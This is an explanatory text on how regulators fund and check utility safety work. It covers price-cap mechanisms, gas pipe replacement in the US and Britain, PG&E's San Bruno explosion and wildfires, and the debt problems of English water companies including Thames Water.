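A company's past costs are a poor guide to what it will need when a government orders it to replace thousands of kilometres of old gas pipe. Regulators therefore often fund required safety work outside the price cap. Otherwise even a well-run company could run short of money, because the law gives it little choice about the work and nobody may know the size of the job until crews start digging. A capped company also saves money by postponing work that customers won't miss for years, so safety spending might be one of the first things it cuts.

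The payment rule can influence how soon a company replaces a pipe, or whether it repairs the pipe instead, because the law often leaves those decisions to the company. Critics see no need for special funding because the legal duty to run a safe network applies under any payment rule.

Separate funding is now substantial. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025) gave National Grid's electricity transmission business a core allowance of £4.9 billion for the five years from April 2026. The business received another £3.3 billion, for safety and many other purposes, through pass-throughs, volume drivers and use-it-or-lose-it allowances.

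### How each mechanism works

The Z-factor is an extra term in the cap for costs that the company cannot control:

p1 = p0 (1 + RPI − X + Z)

If the price is £100, inflation is 5%, X is 3% and a new safety rule adds 2% to costs (Z), next year's price is £104 instead of £102. Joskow gives changes in property taxes as an example of a cost that Z can cover. The company gains by doing the work cheaply if the regulator sets Z from an estimate and then keeps it fixed, but it has no reason to economise if the regulator keeps adjusting Z to match actual spending.

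A surcharge, also called a tracker or rider in the United States, adds a specified cost to bills between price reviews. Connecticut approved one for replacing gas mains in January 2014, according to the gas industry's trade association, AGA (2014). If a company spends $10 million on a new main two years before its next review, and depreciation and the return on capital come to $900,000 a year, it loses $1.8 million without a surcharge. A surcharge prevents that loss but gives the company less reason to keep the cost down.

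Balancing accounts track the difference between what customers pay for a task and what the company spends on it. Under a one-way account, the company returns unspent money but bears any overrun. Under a two-way account, the company also returns unspent money, but customers pay for overruns, usually after the regulator has checked that the spending was reasonable. If customers pay £100 million and the company spends £80 million, it returns £20 million under either type of account. If it spends £120 million, it loses £20 million under a one-way account and nothing under a two-way account. California uses balancing accounts for wildfire prevention.

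Britain's use-it-or-lose-it allowance works much like a one-way account. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) reserves it for fairly small sums where the company will decide the details of the work later. A volume driver pays a fixed rate for each unit of work, such as a kilometre of pipe, so it suits jobs where the regulator knows the unit cost but not the quantity.

Ofgem's re-openers let a company ask for more money during a price control when neither the cost nor the quantity was clear at the start. To discourage small claims, Ofgem normally sets a minimum:

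smallest claim = 0.5% of average annual revenue / company's share of overspending

For National Grid's transmission business, this threshold is £13.3 million divided by 25%, or about £53 million. If a new rule required a £50 million project, the company could not apply and would bear about £12.5 million itself. Decisions can also be slow. Gas companies that applied in September 2024 for money to meet changes in safety policy did not get a final answer until December 2025 (Ofgem, *RIIO-2 Re-opener Applications 2025 Final Determinations*, 2025).

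A price control deliverable funds a specified job, and Ofgem takes the money back if the company does not do the job. The deduction is automatic for routine work, but for large projects Ofgem first judges what the company has delivered.

### What full pass-through can cost

The cost of balancing the English grid rose more than fivefold in three years when the company could pass all of it on to customers, then fell to about a third of its original level once the company bore part of it. Joskow also reports that the cost fell by nearly 20% in the three years after a new scheme began in 2001. In these schemes, the company bears a share, such as 30%, of any difference between the actual cost and a target, up to a limit.

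Rewarding cost savings is harder for safety work than for balancing supply and demand. A regulator can quickly see whether supply and demand balance, so it can reward lower balancing costs with little risk of rewarding neglect. But a company that spends less on inspecting pipes may be using better methods or doing fewer inspections.

### American surcharges for old gas mains

Surcharges for replacing gas mains spread after several fatal accidents. After two explosions in Pennsylvania, the federal pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA (2011), urged state commissions to expand their replacement programmes. By 2020, 41 states and the District of Columbia had surcharges or similar mechanisms, according to the Future of Heat Initiative (2025), a group critical of spending on gas networks.

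Companies have since removed a lot of old pipe. Sames, testifying to Congress for the gas industry, said the amount of cast-iron pipe had fallen by nearly 60% over 17 years. But companies without surcharges were replacing pipe too. A comparison of 42 companies with surcharges and 37 others with plenty of old pipe found little difference in the pace of replacement or in leaks. This gives no sign that surcharges had a large effect, though the sample might be too small to reveal a modest one.

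The effect on accidents is even less certain. *Massachusetts (and all states) should end accelerated cost recovery*, a 2026 article opposing the surcharges, reports that the dozen states that replaced the most leak-prone pipe after 2011 did not have fewer significant incidents, relative to system size, than other states. That is weak evidence against replacement, because states with the most dangerous pipe also had the most reason to replace it. PHMSA (2026) urged Massachusetts in April to keep supporting its programme because cast iron and bare steel carry a higher safety risk.

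The increase in cost is much clearer. Massachusetts set out in 2015 to replace more than 6,000 miles of pipe over 20 years. Castigliego, Stasio and Stanton (2020) estimate the cost at $15.5 billion to $16.6 billion. According to the article opposing the surcharges, replacing a mile cost $1.32 million in 2015 and is projected to cost $3.7 million in 2026, an increase far above inflation. The cost is similar in Washington, DC, where the latest extension of the programme provides $34 million for about 8.72 miles, or $3.9 million a mile, according to DC PSC's *Washington Gas Pipeline Replacement Program*.

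More expensive labour or streets that are harder to work in may explain part of the increase in Massachusetts, but the surcharge gave companies little reason to limit it. In April 2025 the state's regulator found that the programme lacked "any meaningful incentive for cost containment". The surcharge also shows only part of the total, because companies periodically move past spending into their ordinary prices. National Grid moved about $601 million in one review and asked to move $1.27 billion in the next. A state Senate bill in 2026 proposed ending the programme by 2030.

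Repairing leaks is much cheaper than replacing pipe. *Erase and Replace*, another article critical of the programme, reports that National Grid paid an average of $4,780 to repair a leak in its Boston division, and $4.7 million to replace a mile of main in 2025. A 7% annual return on $4.7 million is $329,000, which would pay for about 69 repairs. But repairing a leak does not stop the same pipe from breaking elsewhere. *Tragedy of Errors* (2022), by the consumer group PIRG, recounts that many of Chicago's cast-iron pipes leaked or broke in the severe winter of 1976–77.

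Pass-through can also discourage repairs. Hausman and Muehlenbachs (2016) point out that many American gas distributors can charge customers for the gas that leaks away. If a leak wastes $1,000 of gas a year, a $4,780 repair pays for itself in about five years for a company that bears the loss, but never for one that passes the loss on to customers.

### Britain's iron mains

Britain pays for most of this work by the kilometre. The Health and Safety Executive requires gas companies to remove iron mains up to 8 inches across that lie within 30 metres of a building by the end of 2032, the end of a 30-year programme. The gas distribution volume of Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025) allows £6.5 billion for replacing pipes of all kinds between 2026 and 2031. About £3.3 billion of this is for removing some 15,900 kilometres of the smaller mains, an average of £208,000 a kilometre, or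 about £266,000 in London and £165,000 in Scotland. If the London network removed 100 kilometres less than planned, it would lose roughly £27 million of its allowance.

The British cost is about £460,000 a mile, including the pipes that connect individual buildings. This is much lower than the Massachusetts figure, but the British mains are all small, so the payment rule may explain little of the difference.

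Ofgem first proposed to stop paying once a company had exceeded its target by 3%. One company, SGN, said networks were probably forecasting less work to avoid exceeding the limit. Ofgem accepted this and removed the limit, since companies have to finish the work by 2032 anyway.

It can also be hard to define a completed job. Companies must deal with "stubs", short pieces of iron pipe left attached to other mains. When Northern Gas Networks crews dug for stubs that the company had identified from its records, they found fewer than 20% of them. Ofgem will pay less for a fruitless dig than for making a stub safe, and will limit the number of fruitless digs it pays for. This gives companies a reason to check their records before digging.

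Where safety rules do not require a company to replace a pipe, Ofgem pays for replacement only if the benefits will exceed the cost by 2037. It provides some extra money for repairs instead. The companies objected that people will still be using the network after 2037 and that the rule could exclude necessary safety work. Ofgem replied that future demand for gas is uncertain, and that some of the larger pipes Wales & West Utilities wanted to replace would not pay back until 2051.

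Companies became slower to repair leaks during the previous price control despite generous funding for new pipe, so Ofgem added a penalty of up to 0.5% of base revenue. The penalty applies if a company completes fewer than 75% of outstanding repairs within seven days or fewer than 90% within 28 days.

### Cyber-security

Cyber-security is harder to plan than pipe replacement because the threats change, so Ofgem funds it in several ways. It funds defined projects through price control deliverables, and smaller ones during the first three years through use-it-or-lose-it allowances. Companies can apply for more money in April 2028 if the threat, the technology or government policy has changed significantly. Ofgem may refuse to fund equipment that falls short of the security standard networks must meet by December 2027.

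Ofgem keeps the cyber-security allowances and the projects companies have promised secret for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the allowances are reasonable, or whether a company has presented an ordinary computer upgrade as a security project. Ofgem does publish each company's funding for data and digital systems, which totals £877 million.

### Four ways to pay for the same work

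Suppose the law requires safety work that the regulator expects to cost 100. The table shows the company's gain or loss under four payment rules, excluding any fines or accident costs. The generous return is one percentage point above the cost of capital, and that extra point is worth about 7 on an investment of 100 that lasts 20 years.

| Payment rule | Done well for 100 | Done well for 90 | Done well for 120 | Half done for 50 | Done badly for 60 |
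|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the cap | 0 | +10 | −20 | +50 | +40 |
| Passed through at cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed through with a generous return | +7 | +6.3 | +8.4 | +3.5 | +4.2 |
| Fixed payment on verified delivery | 0 | +10 | −20 | 0 | +40, or −60 if caught |

When required safety work is funded inside the price cap, the company profits most by leaving part of it undone. If the company can instead pass the actual cost on to customers, it no longer gains by skipping work, but it has no reason to look for a cheaper method. If it also earns a generous return on that spending, the most expensive method is the most profitable.

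Paying the company once delivery is verified rewards it for working efficiently but not for leaving work undone. This depends on good inspection, because if inspectors catch bad work less than 40% of the time, the company can expect to earn more by doing the job badly than by doing it well for 100. The legal duty still matters because a company that would have to spend 120 would rather not start.

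### Choosing a mechanism

Separate funding is worthwhile only if the company would otherwise do less of the work or do it later. A regulator can leave a predictable annual inspection inside the cap if someone would quickly notice that the company had skipped it. Where the company might skimp, payment on delivery works best, provided someone can check the quality of the work. If nobody can, pass-through at cost may waste money but does not reward the company for doing less. The balancing example supports making the company bear a share of the cost when it can influence that cost and the results are easy to check.

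Any separate fund also gives the company a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety work. Suppose the cap includes £20 million a year for maintenance, and the company moves £5 million of that work into a safety surcharge. Customers pay the £5 million twice unless the regulator lowers the cap by the same amount. A company can also use a safety programme to pay for other improvements. PIRG argues that Chicago's gas company did this by prioritising higher pressure across its whole network, while consistently missing its annual work targets.

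Sometimes it is unclear whether safety work qualifies for extra funding, even when no company is trying to exploit the rules. British gas companies may have to redo old disconnections because the Health and Safety Executive has clarified the standard they must meet. Ofgem first refused to consider extra money, arguing that customers should not pay to correct substandard work. It later accepted that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the requirement, and agreed to let them apply for funding. But it rejected requests to let companies claim for any cost that a change in safety policy might cause.

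*Careful Management of Cost Trackers*, a guide from the American energy research group RMI, recommends that regulators decide in advance which costs qualify, monitor the spending, and end a surcharge when it is no longer appropriate. An end date set at the start, like the 2032 deadline for Britain's smaller iron mains, would require a company to make a new case for any further spending.

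## Checking that safety money is spent: PG&E's pipeline explosion and wildfires

Funding safety work protects nobody if the company spends the money on something else or inspects the wrong pipe. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California, is under rate-of-return regulation, so it could expect to recover reasonable safety spending from customers. Yet one of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010, killing eight people, and one of its power lines started a fire in 2018 that killed 85.

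### The pipe under San Bruno

At 6:11 p.m. on 9 September 2010, a 30-inch gas pipeline called Line 132 ruptured under a residential street in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The gas ignited, and the fire destroyed 38 homes. Eight people died and 58 were injured.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that PG&E had installed a defective section of pipe in 1956. According to the NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), the lengthwise seam of one short piece was only partly welded, and the flaw would have been visible at the time. The flaw grew for 54 years, until electrical work at a terminal caused the pressure to rise.

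A water-pressure test would probably have revealed the faulty weld. The line's limit was 400 pounds per square inch, and the standard test pressure for a new pipeline in such an area was one and a half times the limit, or 600. California began requiring these tests in 1961 and the federal government in 1970, but both exempted existing pipelines.

PG&E's records wrongly described the section as seamless pipe, as NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) notes, so its engineers had no obvious reason to look for a bad seam there. But they had warnings about other parts of the line. In 1988 a flawed seam caused a leak nine miles away, but PG&E listed the cause as unknown and put the records in its accounting files, according to IBEW 1245 (2011), an electrical workers' union.

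PG&E checked Line 132 with a method that detects corrosion on the outside of a pipe but not bad seams. Federal rules would have required a seam test if the pressure had exceeded its maximum from the previous five years. In 2003 and 2008 PG&E deliberately raised the pressure to 400 psi, which kept the five-year maximum high and let the company keep treating any seam defects as stable. A federal official testified that nobody had meant the rule to be used this way. A device that travels inside the pipe could have found the defect, but only after major alterations to the line.

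After the rupture, PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas. Remotely controlled valves could have saved about an hour. State inspectors had pointed out in 2005 that PG&E had no process for considering such valves. PG&E replied with a memorandum arguing that the valves would do little for safety, and the state apparently never examined the argument.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates both PG&E's prices and its pipeline safety, audited the company's inspection programme in 2005 and 2010 but found almost none of the problems that federal investigators later identified. Its auditors concentrated on written procedures and only spot-checked the data on individual pipes. ISHN reported that Deborah Hersman, chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, accused regulators of "a blind trust" in the companies they oversaw.

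### What PG&E spent and what it earned

The CPUC's safety staff hired Overland Consulting to compare PG&E's spending on gas transmission with what the commission had authorised, and PG&E hired its own expert. The table combines Overland's revised spending figures, from *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (Harpster, 2012), with profit figures quoted by the Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013), the commission office that represents customers.

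| | Overland | PG&E's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, 1997–2010 | $117 million less than authorised | $262 million more |
| Running costs, 1997–2010 | $40 million less than authorised | $19 million more |
| Revenue beyond what PG&E needed to earn its allowed return, 1999–2010 | $430 million | $480 million |

The two sides could disagree about whether PG&E had spent too little because, for several of these years, the commission had approved settlements that fixed prices without setting an investment budget. Each expert had to estimate the intended investment from the prices. PG&E invested $610 million between 2008 and 2010. Overland calculated that the settlement had allowed for $662 million, and PG&E's expert calculated $335 million.

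Overland's figure is more plausible for those three years, because the other figure relies on plans made for 2005 and implies that PG&E overspent by 82% while its managers were cutting budgets. But the total investment shortfall Overland calculated is only 7% of the authorised amount, so different assumptions could change it considerably. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, a summary by the consultants who did PG&E's analysis, maintains that spending equalled or exceeded the authorised levels.

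Nobody disputed that the business was very profitable. PG&E's own expert estimated that it earned an average return on equity of 14.6%, compared with an allowed 11.2%. Much of the excess came from higher revenue rather than from cuts to safety work. By Overland's revised estimate, revenue was $244 million more than the commission had authorised, and PG&E would have received that money even if it had spent its whole budget. It could have used some of the surplus to make the pipelines safer.

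The audit's findings about particular cuts are more troubling than the totals. Until 2000, PG&E had a programme to replace 15 miles of old gas pipeline a year, which would have replaced 165 miles by the end of 2010. It switched to choosing projects by risk and replaced less than 25 miles. Overland found no consistent method of ranking the pipes, and internal documents described the change as a way to save $60 million over ten years. Replacing so much less pipeline could be sensible only if the remaining pipes were safe. From 2008, PG&E also postponed some inspections and replaced others with a cheaper method that looks only for external corrosion. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates cited these findings while arguing against PG&E, but PG&E's financial expert did not contest them.

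It is uncertain whether more money would have prevented the explosion. The Division thought the old programme might have replaced the defective section in time. But a programme that chose pipes by risk would have relied on records that described that section as seamless, so a bigger budget could easily have gone to other pipes.

### How unspent money becomes profit

Because prices stay fixed between reviews, rate-of-return regulation acts like a price cap until the next review. Suppose a commission allows $50 million a year for inspections and the company spends $40 million. If the next review is three years away, the company keeps $30 million before tax, unless it has to return the money through a balancing account.

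Postponing investment is also profitable, as it is under a price cap. If the allowed return is generous, the most profitable plan is to build just before the next review and then earn the return for the rest of the asset's life. A utility can therefore neglect a project for years and still want a larger asset base in the long run.

The company is usually free to do this. As the Division pointed out, a commission uses the itemised costs in a rate case to calculate prices, but they do not bind the company to spend the money that way. This freedom is useful, since a company that discovers a dangerous valve should not have to wait three years for permission to repair it. But it also means that customers can pay for safety work that the commission approved and the company never did.

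### A penalty paid in pipelines

In 2014 an administrative law judge found that PG&E had committed 32 violations, many of which had continued for years and counted as 59,255 separate offences (Wetzell (2014), in *Presiding Officer's Decision*). The commission modified that decision and in April 2015 imposed a penalty of $1.6 billion, its largest until then. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations* gives the breakdown:

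- $850 million for safety improvements to gas pipelines
- $400 million in credits on customers' bills
- $300 million as a fine paid to the state
- about $50 million for other safety measures

According to a PG&E filing, the commission later set the investment part of the $850 million at $688.5 million. PG&E could not add this sum to its asset base, so shareholders paid for the new equipment and earned no return on it. This put more of the money into pipelines than a fine would have, and it kept PG&E from profiting from repairs to fix the results of past neglect.

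The penalty was almost four times the $430 million of extra revenue. But if all of that revenue had come from neglecting safety, a company that put its chance of being caught below 27% would still have expected to profit, leaving aside compensation to victims. The commission's president, Michael Picker, doubted that even this penalty would change PG&E's behaviour. He noted that the company's share price had risen 3% in the month after he proposed the penalty, KQED reported. The price may have risen only because investors had feared a harsher penalty.

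### The hook that started the Camp Fire

On 8 November 2018 a worn steel hook broke on a transmission tower in Butte County. A live cable touched the tower, and molten metal fell into dry vegetation, according to BTW Media. The resulting Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and nearly 19,000 buildings in all.

The line was about a century old. CPUC staff concluded that PG&E should have had the tower climbed and inspected, which might have revealed the wear, and that "timely replacement" of the hook could have prevented the fire (San Francisco Chronicle, 2019). PG&E had no record of a climbing inspection of that tower since at least 2001. KTVU's *PG&E failed to inspect aging tower before deadly Camp Fire* reports that the staff listed 12 violations, including the failure to replace the hook and to inspect the tower thoroughly.

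Climbing towers to inspect them takes skilled labour, on which PG&E earns no return, and the company could skip the climbs for years without customers noticing. But nobody did an audit of this line comparable to Overland's, so the evidence that PG&E profited from missed inspections is weaker here than for its gas pipelines.

In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. The fine was about $3.5 million, trivial for a company of its size, but the civil claims were much larger. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, California courts make a utility pay for property that its equipment damages even if the utility was not careless. The courts reason that the utility can spread the cost among its customers. But the CPUC lets a utility pass this cost on to customers only if the utility acted prudently, and in 2017 it refused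 to let San Diego Gas & Electric recover $379 million from its customers for fires ten years earlier.

PG&E estimated that claims from fires in 2017 and 2018 could exceed $30 billion, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It settled for about $25.5 billion, including $13.5 billion for individual victims, half of it in PG&E shares. Victims eventually received only about 70% of what the trust handling their claims had approved. Strict liability should make a company take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but PG&E could not pay for all the harm, and even the prospect of bankruptcy did not lead it to replace the hook.

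### Reporting the spending and ranking the risks

After San Bruno, the commission ordered PG&E to report regularly on its gas safety spending. These reports are useful only if readers know what the spending is compared with. In 2017 PG&E spent $1.2 billion on gas transmission and storage. PG&E's *Gas Transmission and Storage Safety Report* describes this as in line with what the commission had approved, though it was well below the roughly $1.5 billion PG&E had budgeted.

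The commission later required energy utilities to compare authorised and actual spending on work that reduces risk. In 2020 PG&E spent 20% more than authorised on investment and 44% more on operations and maintenance, according to the CPUC review. It overspent by 132% on operating and maintaining its local electricity network, mostly on cutting vegetation, maintaining overhead wires and patrolling lines.

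After the fires, PG&E had strong reasons to do more work, and special accounts let it ask customers to repay much of the cost later, so underspending was no longer the problem. A spending report can show that a company has not kept the safety money, but it doesn't show whether the company trimmed the right trees, even if it spent twice its budget.

Regulators try to deal with this by ranking projects. In 2012 commission staff told PG&E to include a risk assessment of its whole system in its next rate case (CPUC). California's large energy utilities must now put a money value on the risk each project removes, much as British networks do, and divide that value by the project's cost.

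Suppose inspecting old towers costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion fire from 0.2% to 0.1%. This reduces expected losses by $10 million a year, or $10 for each dollar spent. The method can rank a cheap inspection above a much larger construction project. But it depends on the company's data, and a ranking based on PG&E's 2009 records would have missed the seam in the pipe under San Bruno.

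### Limiting the cost of the next fire

In July 2019 California passed AB 1054, a law to keep its utilities solvent after large fires. It created a fund of up to $21 billion to pay claims, with about half the money coming from customers and half from the shareholders of the three big electricity companies. If the commission finds that a company acted imprudently, the company must repay the fund.

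A company can limit that repayment by holding a safety certificate, which requires an approved wildfire plan, a safety committee on its board, and executive pay linked to safety, among other things. The commission then presumes that the company acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt. If the commission finds that the company acted unreasonably, the company's repayments over three years normally cannot exceed 20% of the shareholders' stake in its transmission and distribution assets. If that stake is $20 billion, the limit is $4 billion, even if a fire costs $10 billion.

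The threat of losing this protection gives the company a strong incentive to meet the conditions. But the conditions mostly concern plans and management, and the limit stops the company's potential loss from increasing with the size of the fire. Critics objected that PG&E could hardly qualify just after pleading guilty to causing 84 deaths, but the state gave it a certificate in January 2021. That July, a tree touching a PG&E line started the Dixie Fire, which burned almost a million acres.

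The law also barred the three companies from earning a return on equity on the first $5 billion of their wildfire investment. PG&E's share was about $3.2 billion. Suppose shareholders normally fund half of a $100 million project at 10% and lenders fund the rest at 5%. Customers then pay $7.5 million in the first year, excluding depreciation and taxes. If the company borrows the whole sum at 5%, customers pay $5 million, and shareholders have no reason to prefer a more expensive project. But they also have no financial reason to want the project at all, so the state has to require it.

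In January 2025 the Eaton Fire near Los Angeles, which investigators linked to Southern California Edison's equipment, threatened to use up the fund. Legislators responded that September by adding $18 billion to it, again split between customers and shareholders, and barring utilities from earning a return on equity on another $6 billion of investment.

### Burying lines or insulating them

The opposite worry is that PG&E will spend too much on safety, or at least on the most expensive kind. In 2021 it announced a plan to bury 10,000 miles of power lines. Consumer groups argued that PG&E preferred burying lines to insulating the existing wires because it would earn more on the larger investment. In its 2023 rate case, burying a mile cost roughly $3 million and insulating one about $800,000. PG&E estimated that burying a line prevents about 98% of ignitions and insulating it about 65%.

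The better choice depends on whether money or the number of dangerous lines is the main limit. The table assumes that every mile is equally dangerous.

| | Miles treated | Cost | Risk removed, in miles' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bury, with $300 million to spend | 100 | $300 million | 98 |
| Insulate, with $300 million to spend | 375 | $300 million | 244 |
| Bury the 100 most dangerous miles | 100 | $300 million | 98 |
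| Insulate the 100 most dangerous miles | 100 | $80 million | 65 |

If there are plenty of dangerous lines, insulating them removes two and a half times as much risk as burying them for the same money. If only 100 miles are dangerous, burying them removes 50% more risk than insulating them, but costs an extra $220 million. At a 7% return, that extra spending costs customers about $15 million in the first year, or $154,000 a mile, before depreciation. Burial is then worthwhile for a mile of line that would otherwise cause an average of $1 million of fire damage a year, because the extra protection is worth $330,000 a year. It is not worthwhile if the expected damage is $100,000 a year, since the extra protection is then worth only $33,000.

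PG&E replies that a falling tree can still bring down an insulated wire, and that buried lines need much less tree trimming and fewer deliberate shutdowns in windy weather. These advantages strengthen the case for burying lines, but PG&E still has a conflict of interest. If its allowed return is one percentage point above its cost of capital, it gains $30,000 in the first year from each mile it buries and $8,000 from each mile it insulates.

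PG&E gains even less from changing the settings on existing equipment. In 2021 it began setting many of its lines to switch off within a tenth of a second of a fault. It reported that ignitions on these lines in 2022 were 68% below the 2018–2020 average, after allowing for weather. This is similar to the estimated effect of insulation, at a small fraction of the cost. However, the change made service less reliable, and customers had more than 2,000 power cuts on those lines that year.

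In November 2023 the commission approved a compromise for PG&E to bury about 1,230 miles of line and insulate 778 miles of wire from 2023 to 2026. PG&E has since filed a ten-year plan to bury 5,000 miles, half its original goal, according to Claims Journal's *PG&E Files 10-Year Plan to Underground 5,000 Miles of Power Lines* (2026). At $3 million a mile, that would cost $15 billion. In November 2026 PG&E warned that the commission's proposed rules for such plans could greatly reduce how many miles it buries (CBS News' *Proposed SB 884 implementation would reduce undergrounding of powerlines, PG&E says*).

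### Bills and spending in 2026

PG&E's residential electricity rates roughly doubled in the decade to 2024, partly because of wildfire work. The San Francisco Focal's *California Regulators Approve $456 Million PG&E Rate Hike Despite Consumer Concerns* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the commission unanimously approved another $456 million on an interim basis, adding about $6 a month to the average bill from January. Canary Media's *Why are California regulators rubber-stamping utility rate hikes?* adds that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to curb rising utility costs.

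PG&E's chief executive, Patti Poppe, blames part of the cost on the company's poor credit rating and wants legislators to change the rules on wildfire liability (DiGangi, 2026, *PG&E needs wildfire policy reform to manage tail risk, CEO says*). The rating matters because an extra percentage point of interest on $10 billion of debt costs $100 million a year. But reducing PG&E's liability would also give it less reason to prevent fires, unless regulators could make up for that with better inspections.

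The campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected to the $456 million increase because PG&E was cutting $2 billion of spending while forecasting higher profits (Court (2026), in *CPUC Proposal Would Hand PG&E $456 Million Without a Complete Record*). PG&E may be neglecting necessary work to raise profits, or the cuts may be a reasonable way to hold down bills. To tell which, the commission must find out what work PG&E has postponed and how dangerous the delay is.

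The commission may get a chance to ask for that information routinely. In September 2026 it moved to revise its rules for rate cases, which it had not comprehensively updated since 2007. Commissioner Darcie Houck suggested looking more closely at the link between utilities' performance and their compensation, according to *California PUC to revise general rate case plan around transparency goals* (DiGangi, 2026).

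## Regulating finance and enforcement as well as prices: English water

PG&E went bankrupt because of claims from fire victims. Thames Water, which serves about 16 million people in and around London, came close to insolvency after years of heavy borrowing, without any comparable disaster. Price caps limit what English water companies may charge, but not how much debt they may take on. When these companies neglect their sewers, they lose no customers, and much of the harm falls on rivers, wildlife and swimmers.

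### A fresh start in 1989

Before selling the ten regional water authorities in 1989, the government wrote off about £5 billion of their debt and gave them about £1.5 billion in cash. The new companies therefore began with almost no debt, but they had extensive work to do, much of it to meet European standards for drinking water and sewage. To pay for this work, the government turned RPI−X into RPI+K, where K was the annual rise above inflation that each company needed to fund its investment.

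The old water authorities had policed their own pollution. In 1989 that job went to a separate environmental regulator, now the Environment Agency in England, while the Drinking Water Inspectorate took charge of tap water quality and Ofwat of prices. According to the Independent Water Commission's *Summary Report*, a government-commissioned review published in 2025, the drawback is that the first two regulators determine much of what companies must spend, and Ofwat then decides how much they may collect from customers. No regulator was responsible for judging a company as a whole.

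### What got better

Water quality improved a great deal in some respects. Drinking water is now among the safest in the world, and companies consistently meet strict standards. In the early 1990s, fewer than a third of England's bathing waters met the highest standard of the time, while in 2025, 93% met the minimum standard under a tougher test. Sewage works cut the phosphorus they put into rivers by about two-thirds between 1995 and 2020.

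Leakage in England and Wales has fallen by more than a third since the mid-1990s. Most of that fall came in the few years after Ofwat began setting each company a leakage target in 1997. Progress was then slow for almost two decades.

In these cases, someone outside the company set a measurable standard, and customers paid for the work. The improvements are good evidence that companies can invest heavily in quality under a price cap. They don't show that private ownership was the cause, since publicly owned companies elsewhere in Europe had to meet the same directives.

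Only 14.3% of England's rivers, lakes and estuaries had good ecological status in the Environment Agency's latest assessment (Marsh, 2026, *Just 14% of England’s surface waters achieve good ecological status*). This figure is a poor guide to the water companies' own performance, because a river that fails on one element fails overall, and farms cause much of the damage.

### How borrowing raises the owners' return

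By 2023 the water companies owed more than £60 billion. They had also paid out more than £50 billion in dividends since privatisation, or nearly £80 billion after adjusting for inflation. Much of the debt paid for long-term investment, and it is normal to borrow to build a treatment works that will last 40 years, but owners can also gain when a company borrows without investing.

Ofwat sets the allowed return for an imaginary company with a standard mixture of debt and shareholders' money. Suppose a company has an asset base of £10 billion, and Ofwat assumes that lenders fund 60% of it at 4% interest and shareholders fund the rest at 8%. The allowed return is

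(0.6 × 4%) + (0.4 × 8%) = 5.6%

This brings in £560 million a year regardless of how the company finances itself. If it borrows another £2 billion and pays the money to its shareholders, its finances change as follows.

| | 60% debt | 80% debt |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' remaining stake | £4 billion | £2 billion |
| Annual interest | £240 million | £320 million |
| Left for shareholders | £320 million (8%) | £240 million (12%) |
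| Left after an unexpected cost of £250 million | £70 million | −£10 million |

The shareholders' percentage return rises by half, although customers pay the same and the company owns the same pipes. The Commission's *Final Report* (2025) concludes that Ofwat's method may have encouraged companies to take on more debt in this way.

The higher return may only compensate shareholders for the extra risk they take. In the last row, a cost that would reduce profits at 60% debt causes a loss at 80%. Lenders may also charge more as debt grows. If shareholders and lenders bore all of the extra risk, a regulator might reasonably leave the choice of debt level to them.

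Ofwat took that view for many years. It based bills on its imaginary company, so customers didn't pay directly for a real company's unusual debts, and it expected investors to bear the consequences of their decisions. The Commission accepts that, until recently, governments also encouraged Ofwat to scale back its oversight.

But investors don't bear all of the risk. A water company has to keep running even if it goes bankrupt, so its lenders can expect the government to step in before the water supply stops. A company short of cash can also postpone replacing its sewers, which harms rivers now and leaves later customers to pay for the work. The public therefore has an interest in how much a water company borrows, even if its prices are exactly right.

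In 2018 Ofwat introduced a rule requiring companies with very high debt to share the resulting gains with customers. The Competition and Markets Authority removed this rule in 2021 for the four companies that had disputed their price controls. In 2023 Ofwat used new legal powers to require companies to take account of their performance and financial health before paying dividends.

Licences also require a company to keep an investment-grade credit rating, meaning that rating agencies consider it fairly safe to lend to. This requirement is better at revealing financial trouble than at fixing it. South East Water lost that rating after droughts and major supply failures, which broke its licence, according to its *Annual Financial Report 2026*. Ofwat accepted the company's promises to repair its finances, because punishing it would have left it with even less money.

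### Thames Water

A group led by the Australian bank Macquarie bought Thames Water in 2006. By the time Macquarie sold its last shares in 2017, Thames Water's debt had risen from about £3 billion to nearly £11 billion, and its owners had received large dividends. The worst consequences came after Macquarie had left.

Higher inflation and interest rates later made the debt more expensive. In 2024 the shareholders refused to put in more money, and in 2025 Thames needed an emergency loan of up to £3 billion at 9.75% interest. Its debt rose from £18.52 billion to £19.81 billion in the six months to September 2026, while pre-tax profit fell to £156 million from £414 million a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan*, 2026).

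Thames Water's senior creditors have offered to take over the company. Under their latest plan, reported in Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026), they would write off £6.4 billion, about 40% of the highest-ranking debt, and provide £3.5 billion of new equity. The government would receive a "golden share", which would let it veto changes of control and enforce the new owners' promises. The plan also includes more than £6.5 billion of new debt. If Thames eventually borrowed all of it without repaying other loans, it would again owe about £20 billion, but it would have more equity to absorb losses.

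Thames's board has recommended the plan, but Ofwat had not made a decision by 2 December (Wraight, *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*, 2026). The company has agreed with creditors to postpone debts due in 2027 until March 2028, subject to a court hearing on 13 January (Wraight, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors*, 2026).

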